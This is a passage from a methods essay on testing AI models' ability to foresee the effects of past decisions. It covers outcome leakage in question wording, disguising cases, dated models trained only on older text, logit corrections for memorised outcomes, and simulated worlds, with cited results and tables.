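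If a tester can score a question before its deadline, that alone may also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be "yes", because otherwise the traveller could not know yet. Likewise, if a test in 2026 asks whether a government will repeal a law by 2030, and the tester already has the answer, the government must have repealed it. A model can use this clue only if it knows or guesses that the test is retrospective. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another had this flaw.

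To measure how much the wording reveals about the outcome, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 to answer questions without any documents. The model predated the outcomes and was too weak to do much real forecasting. On the four-option questions from the dataset with the Detroit example, it reached up to 80% accuracy, compared with 25% from guessing. It still scored 55% on new questions that they generated by the same method with a newer model and better prompts. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it scored 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% from guessing. Most of the leakage therefore seems to come from writing the questions after the event.

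### Preparing a case file that does not reveal the outcome

A tester can avoid most of these leaks by controlling who prepares each part of the case file and what they have seen:

1. Use only documents published before the decision date, in versions captured at the time, and give the model the original text instead of a summary. If the documents are too long, someone who does not know the outcome should shorten them.
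2. Have someone who has not seen the outcome read the file and write the questions. This is hardly possible for New Coke, but it is for most decisions drawn from a complete list. For famous cases, the tester can ask the same set of questions about every decision, such as whether an affected party will sue or another government will retaliate. The choice of question then reveals nothing about the case.
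3. Set numerical thresholds by a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues do this for economic statistics, for example by asking whether British growth will exceed the figure for the previous quarter.
4. Give every question a deadline that has already passed, and check that the record could have confirmed either answer.
5. Add plausible effects that did not occur, written in as much detail as the real ones. Failed predictions from the time are a good source, such as the Bombay government's warning about snake breeding. How many such effects to include is a matter for the scoring.
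6. Give readers the questions without the case file and see how many they answer correctly.

The second step is hard to follow strictly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the writers of some questions in their first release could see the outcomes, despite a procedure designed to prevent this. The last step is therefore worth doing even when the tester trusts the question writers.

With 200 questions, half of them about effects that occurred, a reader who guesses at random will usually get between 43% and 57% right. A score of 65% would mean that the wording helps, but the reason could be harmless, since anyone can guess that a tariff will raise prices. The tester should review the questions that readers got right and rewrite those with giveaway details, such as an oddly precise place or date. Deleting every question that readers got right would leave mostly surprising outcomes.

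Readers who guess from the wording alone must not recognise the decisions, or they may remember the outcomes. A small, old language model like the one Paleka and colleagues trained avoids this problem for recent cases. The tester can report the wording-only score as a baseline. If readers get 65% without the case file and the model being tested gets 68% with it, that model has shown very little ability to work out what the decisions would cause.

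## Disguising cases by changing names and dates

Even if a case file contains no leaks, a model may recognise a famous decision and recall what happened next. A tester can try to prevent this by disguising the case, changing the names, dates or setting so that the model cannot tell which case it is. Unlike simulated ignorance, which relies on the model to suppress what it knows, a disguise removes the cues that would let it recall the outcome. It is hard to remove enough cues without changing the problem.

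### From new names to a new setting

The New Coke case is hard to disguise because it is so well known. The table shows a short account of it disguised in four steps, each of which keeps the earlier changes.

| Change | What the model reads | Clues that survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | On 23 April 1985 Coca-Cola replaces the recipe of its main drink, after taste tests with nearly 200,000 consumers. Its lead over Pepsi has been slipping for 15 years. | All of them |
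| Names replaced | On 23 April 1985 Company A replaces the recipe of its main soft drink, after taste tests with nearly 200,000 consumers. Its lead over Company B has been slipping for 15 years. | The exact date and the number of tasters |
| Date shifted | On 9 September 1985 Company A replaces the recipe of its main soft drink, after taste tests with nearly 200,000 consumers. Its lead over Company B has been slipping for 15 years. | The number of tasters, the decade and the industry |
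| Numbers altered | On 9 September 1985 Company A replaces the recipe of its main soft drink, after taste tests with about 130,000 consumers. Its lead over Company B has been slipping for 11 years. | A leading soft-drink maker gives up its recipe |
| Setting moved | On 9 September 1985 the maker of a country's best-selling toothpaste replaces its flavour, after taste tests with about 130,000 consumers. Its lead over a rival has been slipping for 11 years. | A shrinking lead, large tests, then the replacement of a popular product |

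The first three changes leave the story intact, and only one famous story involves a soft-drink maker replacing its main recipe, so a model could identify it. Changing the product to toothpaste hides the case better, though a model may still notice the resemblance. But the tester then no longer knows the right answer, because people may be less attached to the flavour of their toothpaste than they were to Coke. An obscure decision, such as a small town's new parking charge, is probably unrecognisable once the names and date have changed.

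The tester also has to choose what replaces a name. A label such as "Company A" is neutral but gives the model no information about the company. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes replacing identifying details with similar ones from a different text. The result reads more naturally, but if the tester replaced "Coca-Cola" with "Nestlé", the model might base its prediction on what it knows about Nestlé.

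### Memory and distraction

Most of the evidence on disguise comes from finance, where researchers want to test trading strategies on old news. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. They gave it each headline as published and again with the company's name and main products replaced by "Blahblahblah". They then simulated a strategy that bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, holding each position for no more than about a day.

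They distinguish two ways a company's name can affect a model's answer. Look-ahead bias occurs when the model knows what happened immediately after the headline. Distraction occurs when its general knowledge of the company interferes with its reading of the news. Their example is a headline announcing that Google will publish its quarterly earnings the next day, which is neither good nor bad news. A model with look-ahead bias might call it bad because it remembers that the earnings were poor. A distracted model might call it good because Google did well that year.

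The table gives the strategy's average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the names had no effect.

| Headlines | Original | Disguised | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web, after the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
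| Thomson Reuters, before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, the disguised headlines were more profitable than the originals, even though look-ahead bias should have favored the originals. Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction reduced the originals' returns more than look-ahead bias raised them. The evidence is strongest for the Thomson Reuters headlines, which cover the large S&P 500 companies that GPT-3.5 presumably knew most about. The disguise was imperfect. In one Microsoft headline, the algorithm replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left "Halo Infinite", the title of a Microsoft game.

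One of Glasserman and Lin's examples suggests that knowing the future can distract a model. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan's shares if it saw the company's name and good if it did not. The shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later and they fell 15%. The researchers suspect that the model knew about the collapse. In a foresight test with several follow-up windows, a model that remembers how a story ended could similarly get the early effects wrong. If its score rises when the tester disguises the cases, it may still have been recalling outcomes in the undisguised ones.

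### How often models recognise a disguised text

Engelberg and colleagues developed a more thorough method, which they call "entity neutering". A language model masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text, repeating both steps until an independent model can no longer name the company. In the abstract for a talk at the Universidad de Chile, they report neutering more than 500,000 financial news articles, after which ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than by chance. When the models could not identify the company, the sentiment they extracted from the neutered text agreed with that from the original more than 90% of the time.

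Longer texts are harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu masked identifying details in chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls between 2006 and September 2023, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company, year and quarter (*The Memorization Problem*, 2025).

| Companies | Company correct | Year correct | Year and quarter correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% | 93% |
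| Microsoft | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| Large | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Medium-sized | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| Small | 31% | 33% | 6% |

One statement came from Ethan Allen, a furniture company. The neutered version had no names, places, dates or figures, but it still mentioned delayed shipments, a retail division, design centres and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly identified the company and the first quarter of 2018.

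The model had much more trouble with short texts. Given a single disguised headline about one of the largest companies, it named the right company 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. Given all of a month's disguised headlines about one of the largest companies, always at least ten, it named the right company about 56% of the time. A case record contains many details about one decision, so the results for earnings calls and grouped headlines are more relevant.

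The result also depends on which model does the identifying. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, neutered earnings calls by the same general method, and GPT-4o-mini could name only 9% of the companies. When they instead replaced names, dates and numbers with placeholders, it named 67%. Differences in the texts and periods may partly explain why 9% is so far below the 31–66% that Lopez-Lira and colleagues found with GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is also the larger model, so a disguise that passes a test with a small model may fail with a larger one.

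A model that recognises the real case behind a disguise does not necessarily know the outcome. Given the grouped headlines, GPT-4o named the right company 21% of the time for headlines from before its cutoff and 29% for later ones. The later figure rests on only 133 groups, but the model could not have learned those outcomes in training, so it must have inferred the companies from general knowledge. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes a related distinction for share prices, with strong recall for well-known companies such as Apple and Nvidia but almost random predictions for obscure ones.

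A model that fails to name a disguised case may still know something about its outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that it may still use what it knows about the industry or the state of the economy. A re-identification audit can therefore prove that a disguise has failed, but not that it has removed all knowledge of the outcome.

### Five disguised public events

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) disguises five whole public events, which resemble foresight cases more closely than share-price headlines do: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the US ruling that TikTok must be sold or banned, the threatened removal of the computer maker Super Micro from the Nasdaq, and the escalation of President Trump's tariffs.

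For each event, an automated process collects news and social-media posts and compiles a dated timeline, with facts and public opinion kept apart. It then picks 25 cutoff dates. At each one, the model reads the timeline up to that date and answers questions about what comes next. The disguise has three stages:

1. A replacement table for the event gives a substitute for each name. The program applies it throughout and shifts every date by the same random number of days, up to 180 in either direction.
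2. Three language models try to identify the event and its period. The audit records "high" if a model names the event, "mid" if it names only the type of event, and "low" if it is wrong. If clues remain, the program adds replacements or draws a new date shift, and the models try again, for up to five rounds.
3. A final check compares the disguised timeline with the original and repairs any passages that the replacements have damaged.

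The rule for passing the audit is unclear. The published algorithm continues repairs while any model can name the type of event, but the accompanying text allows release once no model can name the exact event. The final repairs also come after the audit, so they could restore a clue that the three models never check, although people do check the finished files.

The date shift is a weak part of the disguise. It preserves the number of days between events, so a model that recognises one event can work out the shift and recover all the other dates. It also leaves the timeline within six months of its true date, so the model can infer roughly what else was happening in the world. A random draw between −180 and +180 days has about a one in six chance of falling within 30 days of zero, so across five events there is about a 60% chance that at least one first draw is this small. A tester can exclude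 small shifts, but a large shift can move a winter event to summer and make the timeline implausible.

The benchmark has about 25,000 calibration questions, which ask for the probability that something will happen within a certain period, and about 3,100 events whose dates the model has to predict. The calibration score is

S = 100 × (1 − weighted average of |p − y|),

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always answering 50% scores exactly 50. This absolute-error rule rewards exaggerated probabilities, though the models kept the same order when the developers used proper scoring rules instead. On the timing score, always guessing the middle of the relevant 30-day period gives about 50.

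| Model | Calibration | Timing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.9 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5 | 64.9 | 63.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |

All six models were better calibrated than a simple rule based on how often similar events had already occurred in the timeline. The rule scored 53.8. This suggests that the models used more than a base rate, but a model that remembered the events would also beat the rule. The models' average calibration score rose from 66.7 at the early cutoffs to 68.7 at the late ones. The developers take this as a sign that more history makes forecasting easier, but a longer timeline is also easier to recognise.

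### Two readings of a one-point difference

Wang and colleagues also gave the models the timelines with the real names and dates restored. The average calibration score rose by only 1.0 point. They conclude that the models' predictions did not depend on remembering who was involved.

One possible reading is that the models knew little about the particular developments the questions covered, or made little use of what they knew, so restoring the names gave them little to recall. The other is that they had already recognised the disguised events, so the real names added no information. The score of 75.0 mostly reflects forecasting if the first reading is right, but an unknown part of it reflects memory if the second is.

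A small average effect could also hide larger effects on individual events that cancel out. Real names might help a model recall one outcome and distract it on another, as they seem to have done with GPT-3.5. With only five events, a large gain on one could disappear in the average.

In their other check, the developers rescored the models' date predictions as if they referred to the real calendar. The timing scores fell sharply, so the models were not simply reciting the true dates. But this check does not rule out recognition, because a model that recognised an event and worked out the date shift would also give dates on the disguised calendar.

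An experiment could separate the two readings by asking each model two further sets of questions in fresh conversations. In one set, the tester shows it the disguised timeline at each cutoff and asks it to name the event. In the other, the tester gives the real name and date without the timeline and probes for recall of the outcomes. There are three informative results:

- If the model does not recall the outcomes even when given the real name, memory probably contributed little, whether or not it recognised the event.
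- If it recalls the outcomes and also names the disguised event, the disguise failed, and the one-point difference is no evidence of forecasting ability.
- If it recalls the outcomes but cannot name the disguised event, the disguise probably blocked much of the recall. The small difference then suggests that the model made little use of its memory, or that distraction cancelled the benefit.

The tester should also compare events from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Wang and colleagues do not report the models' knowledge cutoffs, but the cutoff dates for the tariff questions span about eight years, so most of that event probably took place before any of the six models finished training. A model's training data cannot contain the outcomes of events after its knowledge cutoff. If restoring the names still raises the score by a point on those events, the gain comes from useful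 background knowledge.

### Useful information that a disguise removes

Wu and colleagues measured this loss using earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. They asked the model how likely each company was to have its credit rating downgraded within a year. When the model read the original transcripts, an estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade. The figure was 4.7 points with placeholders and 4.9 with neutered text. The estimates from the disguised versions added no detectable information beyond the estimate from the original.

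Disguising a case can remove information needed to interpret it. For example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs is probably another sign of trouble at a retailer close to bankruptcy, but it may be a sign of careful cost control at a very profitable technology firm. Once the company's name and the number are removed, the two announcements are indistinguishable.

To see what the model did differently, Wu and colleagues had it rate ten credit risks and quote a passage to support each rating. They attribute about 41% of the lost predictive power to passages that disappeared or that the model replaced with others, and about 59% to the model interpreting the same passage differently. They also restored one type of detail at a time. Restoring only numbers, including dates, or only names of people and organisations recovered more of the lost power than restoring only places. Places may matter more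 for public policy, where the same law can have different effects in different countries.

The gap between original and disguised scores therefore combines at least three effects:

original score − disguised score = recall removed + information lost − distraction removed.

Engelberg and colleagues interpret the gap as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. That holds only if the disguise blocks all recall and removes no harmful distraction. For example, if recall adds 5 points, useful information adds 2, and distraction subtracts 8, a disguise that removes all three raises the score by 1 point, even though recall had added 5. The gap can also be close to zero if the model still remembers most of the outcomes despite the disguise.

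The performance lost to anonymization varies with the task. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested five older models on eleven benchmarks, both with identifying details intact and with them replaced by numbered labels. None of the benchmarks measures forecasting. The largest average loss was 6.9 points, for Qwen2.5-72B. More than half of that came from one benchmark that requires combining information from several documents, where the model's score fell from 0.82 to 0.38. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, four of the five models improved, perhaps because the names had been triggering false associations.

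Deußer and colleagues suggest that more capable models depend more on names, because the disguise lowered the two strongest models' scores the most. This is weak evidence, since the weakest model scored zero or almost zero on two of the benchmarks even without the disguise, so its scores there could hardly fall. Some of the drops also came from formatting problems rather than worse reasoning.

Their comparison of ways to replace names is more useful to a tester. On a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when each name had its own label, 0.58 when general categories such as "city" replaced the names, and 0.52 when the same blank replaced every name. Separate labels let the model keep track of who did what. Telling it that the text had been anonymised made no consistent difference.

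Replacing numbers with labels can remove information a model needs. In one economics question, the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40. When the disguise replaced both figures with labels, one of the five models concluded that the euro had fallen, although the text no longer showed which way it had moved. Multiplying both figures by the same factor would have preserved the direction and the percentage change, but the percentage change may itself be a clue to the case's identity.

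The 2022 chip controls show how disguising a policy case can remove relevant information. If China becomes "Country B", the model cannot use information about the Chinese government's industrial policy or its control of minerals. The tester could add that Country B dominates the supply of certain minerals, but that would hint at the later graphite restrictions. Changing the date by more than a few years would not work either, because the rule's technical thresholds would not make sense in 1995.

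Moving such a case to another setting creates a worse problem, because the new version has no known outcome. A version about two medieval kingdoms and a ban on selling steel might preserve the basic structure, but nothing in the historical record shows that the kingdom under the ban would have retaliated. An expert can judge whether retaliation is likely, but the test would then measure agreement with the expert rather than foresight about a real decision. SocietyBench calls its disguised events "counterfactual social worlds", but it changes only names and dates, so it can still use the real outcomes.

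### A protocol for disguised cases

A tester can use disguise without assuming that it works, provided the test measures both recognition and lost information:

1. Start with the lightest disguise that might work. Give each person and organisation its own label, and have someone who does not know the outcome add the background that the name would have supplied. Shift all the dates together by a substantial amount, unless the season or the economic conditions matter.
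2. Ask someone who knows the subject whether the recorded effects are still the right answers. If they depend on a detail that the disguise has changed, restore it or drop the case.
3. Measure re-identification separately, in new conversations, with the model being tested and at least one stronger model. Ask several times for the decision, the country and the year. Compare the results with a simple guess, such as naming New Coke for every product launch.
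4. Score the model on the original and disguised versions of each case, in separate conversations, using effects that became public before its cutoff and similar effects that became public after it.
5. Mix in invented decisions in the same format. They have no outcomes to score, but they reveal how often the model "recognises" something that never happened. If it gives probabilities near 0% or 100% for real disguised cases but moderate ones for similar invented cases, it may be recalling the real outcomes.

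The before-and-after comparison in step 4 is a difference-in-differences. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Effects became public | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 80% correct | 70% correct | 10 points |
| After the cutoff | 68% correct | 64% correct | 4 points |

The 4-point drop for cases after the cutoff cannot come from lost recall, so it is an estimate of the net effect of lost information and reduced distraction. If that effect is the same for cases before the cutoff, the other 6 points of their drop come from recall that the disguise blocked.

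The disguised score may still include some recall. If the model still recognises 40% of the cases in both periods, and the disguise has no effect on those, the 6 points come from the other 60%. Recall would then have added about 6 / 0.6 = 10 points to the original score, and 4 of those would remain in the disguised score. Recall's real contribution is probably larger, because the cases a model recognises through a disguise tend to be the ones whose outcomes it knows best.

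These estimates need many questions. If disguising a case changes whether the model is right on about one question in five, the 6-point estimate would have a margin of error of almost nine points with 200 questions in each period. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 1,000 in each period, and more if many of the questions concern the same decisions. A smaller test can still measure re-identification, and the tester can report recognised cases separately. If a model keeps recognising New Coke after the names, date and numbers have changed, it is better to leave the case out of the foresight score than to change the product as well.

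## Testing models trained before the outcome

Disguising a case leaves the outcome in the model's parameters. Testing a model that never learned the outcome is safer. A tester can use effects that appeared after the model's training ended, or train a model only on text written before the outcome. Where neither is practical, the tester can adjust an ordinary model's output to account for memorized outcomes, or use a simulated world instead of historical cases.

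### Effects that appear after the cutoff

The cleanest retrospective test uses real decisions whose effects became public only after the model's knowledge ended. The model can't have learned the outcome in training, the tester doesn't have to alter the case, and the test works on the strongest current models. The tester still has to control search results and question wording, and should rely on the measured end of the model's knowledge, not just the developer's stated cutoff date.

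The main weakness of this method is the short time between a model's training cutoff and the present, which FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* puts at typically 6 to 12 months for current models. Testing on older events would require an older model, which FutureSearch calls "a drastic quality reduction". The company sells forecasts of company revenue that run five years or more, but its test questions last only months, and it acknowledges that accuracy on them does not translate directly to its long forecasts.

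The usable period grows as a model ages. *LLMLagBench* found that Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge ended around December 2024, five months before its release in May 2025. A tester who wants to follow decisions for two years after that point has to wait until December 2026, when the model will be 19 months old and much less capable than newer ones.

Many policy effects take about nine months or longer to appear. The rise in other countries' equipment sales to China appeared about eight months after the 2022 chip controls, and the 2019 estimate of how right-to-carry laws affect crime was for ten years after adoption. A test with a nine-month window will therefore contain mostly quick effects, many of them direct. A good score on it is weak evidence that the model can foresee how people will adapt over several years.

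Late effects of older decisions can also qualify. For example, a tester could ask Claude Sonnet 4 about effects of the 2022 chip controls that researchers first documented in 2026. The tester should report that forecast as starting in December 2024, not October 2022.

Developers may also update a model after release. FutureSearch warns that even minor fine-tuning could introduce later facts, although it has never seen this in its own tests. Testers should use a fixed version of the model and measure its knowledge again if the developer changes it.

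### DatedGPT and other dated models

Researchers can get a longer period by training a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models in *DATEDGPT*, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text.

The researchers filtered the text by the date on which a web archive had saved each page. A page saved in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't describe anything that happened in 2016. This avoids the leaks that get past search-engine date filters. They rounded the dates to the year, so a tester should leave a margin around the cutoff.

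Models also need instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers. The usual examples come from present-day people or models and could introduce later knowledge. Yan and colleagues instead built a dated set, called DatedInstruct, separately for each year:

1. A small language model rated documents from that year's training text and picked out suitable ones.
2. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turned each document into questions and answers. It could use only words from the document and a fixed list of function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions.
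3. A script discarded every pair that broke the rule, leaving about 60,000 pairs per year.

The rule makes it hard to add later facts. But present-day models chose the documents and wrote the questions, so they could have favoured subjects that later became important.

To check for leakage, the researchers measured each model's perplexity on company news headlines from 2013 to 2024. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For the model whose training data ends in 2020, perplexity began to rise steadily around the cutoff, and the other models showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that most of the training text predates the cutoffs, though an average over many headlines would not reveal a few later documents.

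### How much the later models gained

Yan and colleagues then estimated how much knowledge of the future helps. They took 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 and had the models rate each as good, neutral or bad news for the company's shares. A model that ended the year before the headline gave a clean rating, f. The 2024 model, which had probably read about the aftermath, gave a second rating, b. They fitted

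next-day return = β₁f + β₂(b − f) + controls + error.

They call β₂ the look-ahead premium. It came to 26.4 basis points of return per standard deviation, with a t-statistic of 10.65.

The premium is clearly not due to chance, but it may not measure look-ahead. Rearranging the equation gives (β₁ − β₂)f + β₂b, so β₂ is positive whenever the second rating adds useful information to the first. Two analysts who make different mistakes would predict better together than either does alone, even if neither knows the future. The researchers could test this by replacing the 2024 model with a second model that also predates the headline. If the premium stayed near 26 points, it would have little to do with look-ahead.

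The simpler comparison gives a smaller difference. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with 28.3 basis points of return for the clean models and 33.0 for the 2024 model. The 2024 model's slightly greater ability could explain part of that gap, since it averaged 41.8 on general benchmarks, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model. Yan and colleagues consider data quality an unlikely explanation, partly because they trained every model from scratch on about the same amount of text.

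He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, reached a milder conclusion with two earlier model families, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. Trading on news processed by ChronoBERT gave a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) comparable to that of state-of-the-art models, so they call look-ahead bias "modest". They add that a statistical model applied to a language model's output can compensate for poor comprehension. Yan and colleagues prompted ChronoGPT directly, without such a model, which may be why it did much worse than DatedGPT (5.8 basis points against 28.3).

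*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a version of ChronoGPT whose training data ends in 1999. This makes it attractive for foresight tests, because its predictions can be checked against more than two decades of outcomes. The paper suggests measuring look-ahead bias by comparing such a model with an ordinary one of similar size, but the result would also reflect any difference in ability between the two models.

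### Models of the more distant past

Other researchers have used much earlier cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) extends the approach to Polish text from before 1918 and mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

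In an early attempt to test how well talkie anticipates the future, Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is weak evidence about foresight, because a description can be surprising just because it contains a new word. A better test would describe two possible results of the same decision in period vocabulary and check whether the model gives the real one a higher probability.

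Scoring probabilities would also suit these models better than asking them to list effects. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the likelihood of given answers, but could not compete with commercial models in free writing.

Historical archives are also hard to date. Talkie names Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and has information about the United Nations, founded in 1945. In TypewriterLM's main source, a journal's catalogue date can be the year the series began, so later volumes passed the date filter. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to these catalogue dates, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

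They tested several models on 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The table shows the share of events for which a model gave correct information that wasn't in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

| | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie (1930) | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures on the right are partly due to weak recall. TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of the events from before its cutoff, so it would probably miss most leaked events too. Relative to each model's recall of pre-cutoff events, leakage is about 1.5% for GPT-1900, 2% for talkie and 3% for TypewriterLM. These rates are still low, but a tester should probe for the particular outcomes in the case records.

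### What a small model's failure shows

Dated models are much weaker than frontier models. The 2024 DatedGPT scored 23.7% on MMLU, a four-option exam in many school and professional subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scores 78% with step-by-step reasoning. If DatedGPT failed to predict that a bounty would lead people to farm rats, the cause might be poor comprehension of the case, so the failure would be almost no evidence that a frontier model without outcome knowledge would fail too.

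Success is more informative. If a model trained on text up to 2021 consistently predicts an effect from 2022, and doesn't predict it for similar decisions that had no such effect, the effect was foreseeable from information available at the time. A frontier model could have predicted it without remembering the outcome. It may still have relied on memory, but the tester has less reason to dismiss its answer.

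More parameters alone will not close the gap. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a point-in-time model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, but Yan and colleagues found that its instruction-tuned version also scored only 23.1% on MMLU. For the distant past, the training text is a problem too. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a "modern twin" of the same design, trained on web text with the same amount of computing. Talkie did worse on average, although removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Levine and colleagues partly blame errors in scanned text. They found that training on conventional machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, rising to about 70% after simple cleaning.

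They estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a large improvement, but still far less capable than the models whose foresight most testers want to measure.

### Subtracting remembered outcomes

Another approach keeps a strong model and changes its output. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A tester with access to the logits can try to lower the ones that memory has raised.

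Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, do this with two small helper models:

1. They fine-tune one small model on the information to forget, such as events after 2010.
2. They fine-tune another on information to retain, such as events before 2010.
3. At each token, they subtract the first model's logits from the second's. The difference is negative for tokens that the forbidden information makes more likely.
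4. They multiply the difference by a strength α and add it to the large model's logits.

In terms of probabilities, the result is

corrected probability ∝ large model × (retain model / forget model)^α.

Suppose a model asked which company a firm will buy gives the real target a 90% probability and another company 10%. The forget model gives them 80% and 20%, and the retain model gives each 50%. The real target's probability falls to 69% with α = 1 and to 36% with α = 2, so the choice of α can reverse the forecast.

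The method assumes that the difference between the small models matches the difference between the large model and a version of it that never saw the outcomes. Merchant and Levy could check this on MUSE, a standard test of removing knowledge from models, by comparing their results with a model retrained without the unwanted text. They picked the settings that came closest to that model, and their method matched or beat earlier ones. For a historical decision, there is usually no retrained model to compare with, so α can't be chosen in a similar way.

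Their financial test used 41 corporate takeovers that Gemma 3 27B had memorised. They split the deals into two groups, suppressed the model's recall of one group at a time, and asked which companies each buyer might consider acquiring. The model then named the real targets significantly less often. Its MMLU score fell only from 77.9% to 77.6% with the formula above, and to 75.1% with a variant that blocks suspect tokens outright. This is good evidence that the method can suppress specific facts with little loss of general ability, but not that the model then makes the forecasts it would have made with no memory of the deals. Some takeovers are predictable, so a model without that memory would still name some of the targets, and nobody knows how many.

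The method also depends on what the tester puts in the forget set. Merchant and Levy had the large model write the training examples about each deal, but a model may not write down an outcome that it recognises only when shown several options. They warn that the correction becomes unreliable if the small models use a different answer format from the large one.

### A penalty for each company and date

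*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* uses a single model and no fine-tuning. Its method, FinCAD, runs the model on two prompts at once. One contains the financial data for a company on a given date. The other omits the data and tells the model to recall what happened. The method then combines the logits:

corrected logits = (1 + α) × logits with data − α × logits from memory.

An automatic search finds the recall instruction that makes the model best at stating from memory whether share prices rose or fell between 2005 and 2015. The strength α then depends on the company and date. The model completes a sentence of the form "After [date], [company] stock went", and the method measures its uncertainty H between "up" and "down", from 0 to 1. Up to a cap,

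α = α_max × min(1, σ/σ_ref) × max(0, (H̄ − H)/Δ).

H̄ is the model's average uncertainty about that company over twelve dates, σ is how much that uncertainty varies across the dates, and σ_ref and Δ are scaling constants. The penalty is large only if the model's confidence changes a lot from date to date and is unusually high on the date being tested. Steady confidence is more likely to reflect a general opinion of the company, which the method tries not to penalize.

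In simulated trading on five very large companies, FinCAD cut Qwen2.5-14B's returns for 2010–2020 by 45% on average and Phi-4's by 19%. For 2025, after both models' cutoffs, Qwen's returns rose by 2% and Phi-4's did not change. Phi-4's result shows that FinCAD's penalty switched off after the cutoff, as intended, but not that it is harmless when on. With a fixed penalty, four of five models lost at most 1.7 points on average on general benchmarks, while DeepSeek-7B lost 21 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

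The correction also made past results a slightly better guide to later ones. The average rank correlation between the models' trading performance in 2010–2020 and in 2025 rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Replacing names with labels lowered the correlation to 0.55, and a stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.48. However, this result comes from only eleven models, one stock index and one later year, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers left out Qwen2.5-14B.

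FinCAD would be hard to apply to most policy decisions. Share prices move every day, so the method can measure the model's confidence on twelve dates, whereas New Coke was launched only once. The formula can also distort probabilities. If a model assigns an effect a 90% probability with the case file and 80% from memory, a penalty of α = 1 raises the forecast to about 95%.

Before using either correction, a tester should apply it at full strength to effects that appeared after the model's cutoff. The model can't have memorized these effects, so if its score falls, the correction has damaged its reasoning or general knowledge. Most commercial developers don't provide the full logits, so for now these corrections are mainly useful for open models.

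### Simulated worlds

A simulation solves the counterfactual problem because the tester can run the same world with and without a decision. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts the game's state at points between turns 90 and 270. To test the effect of a decision, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and continue both versions.

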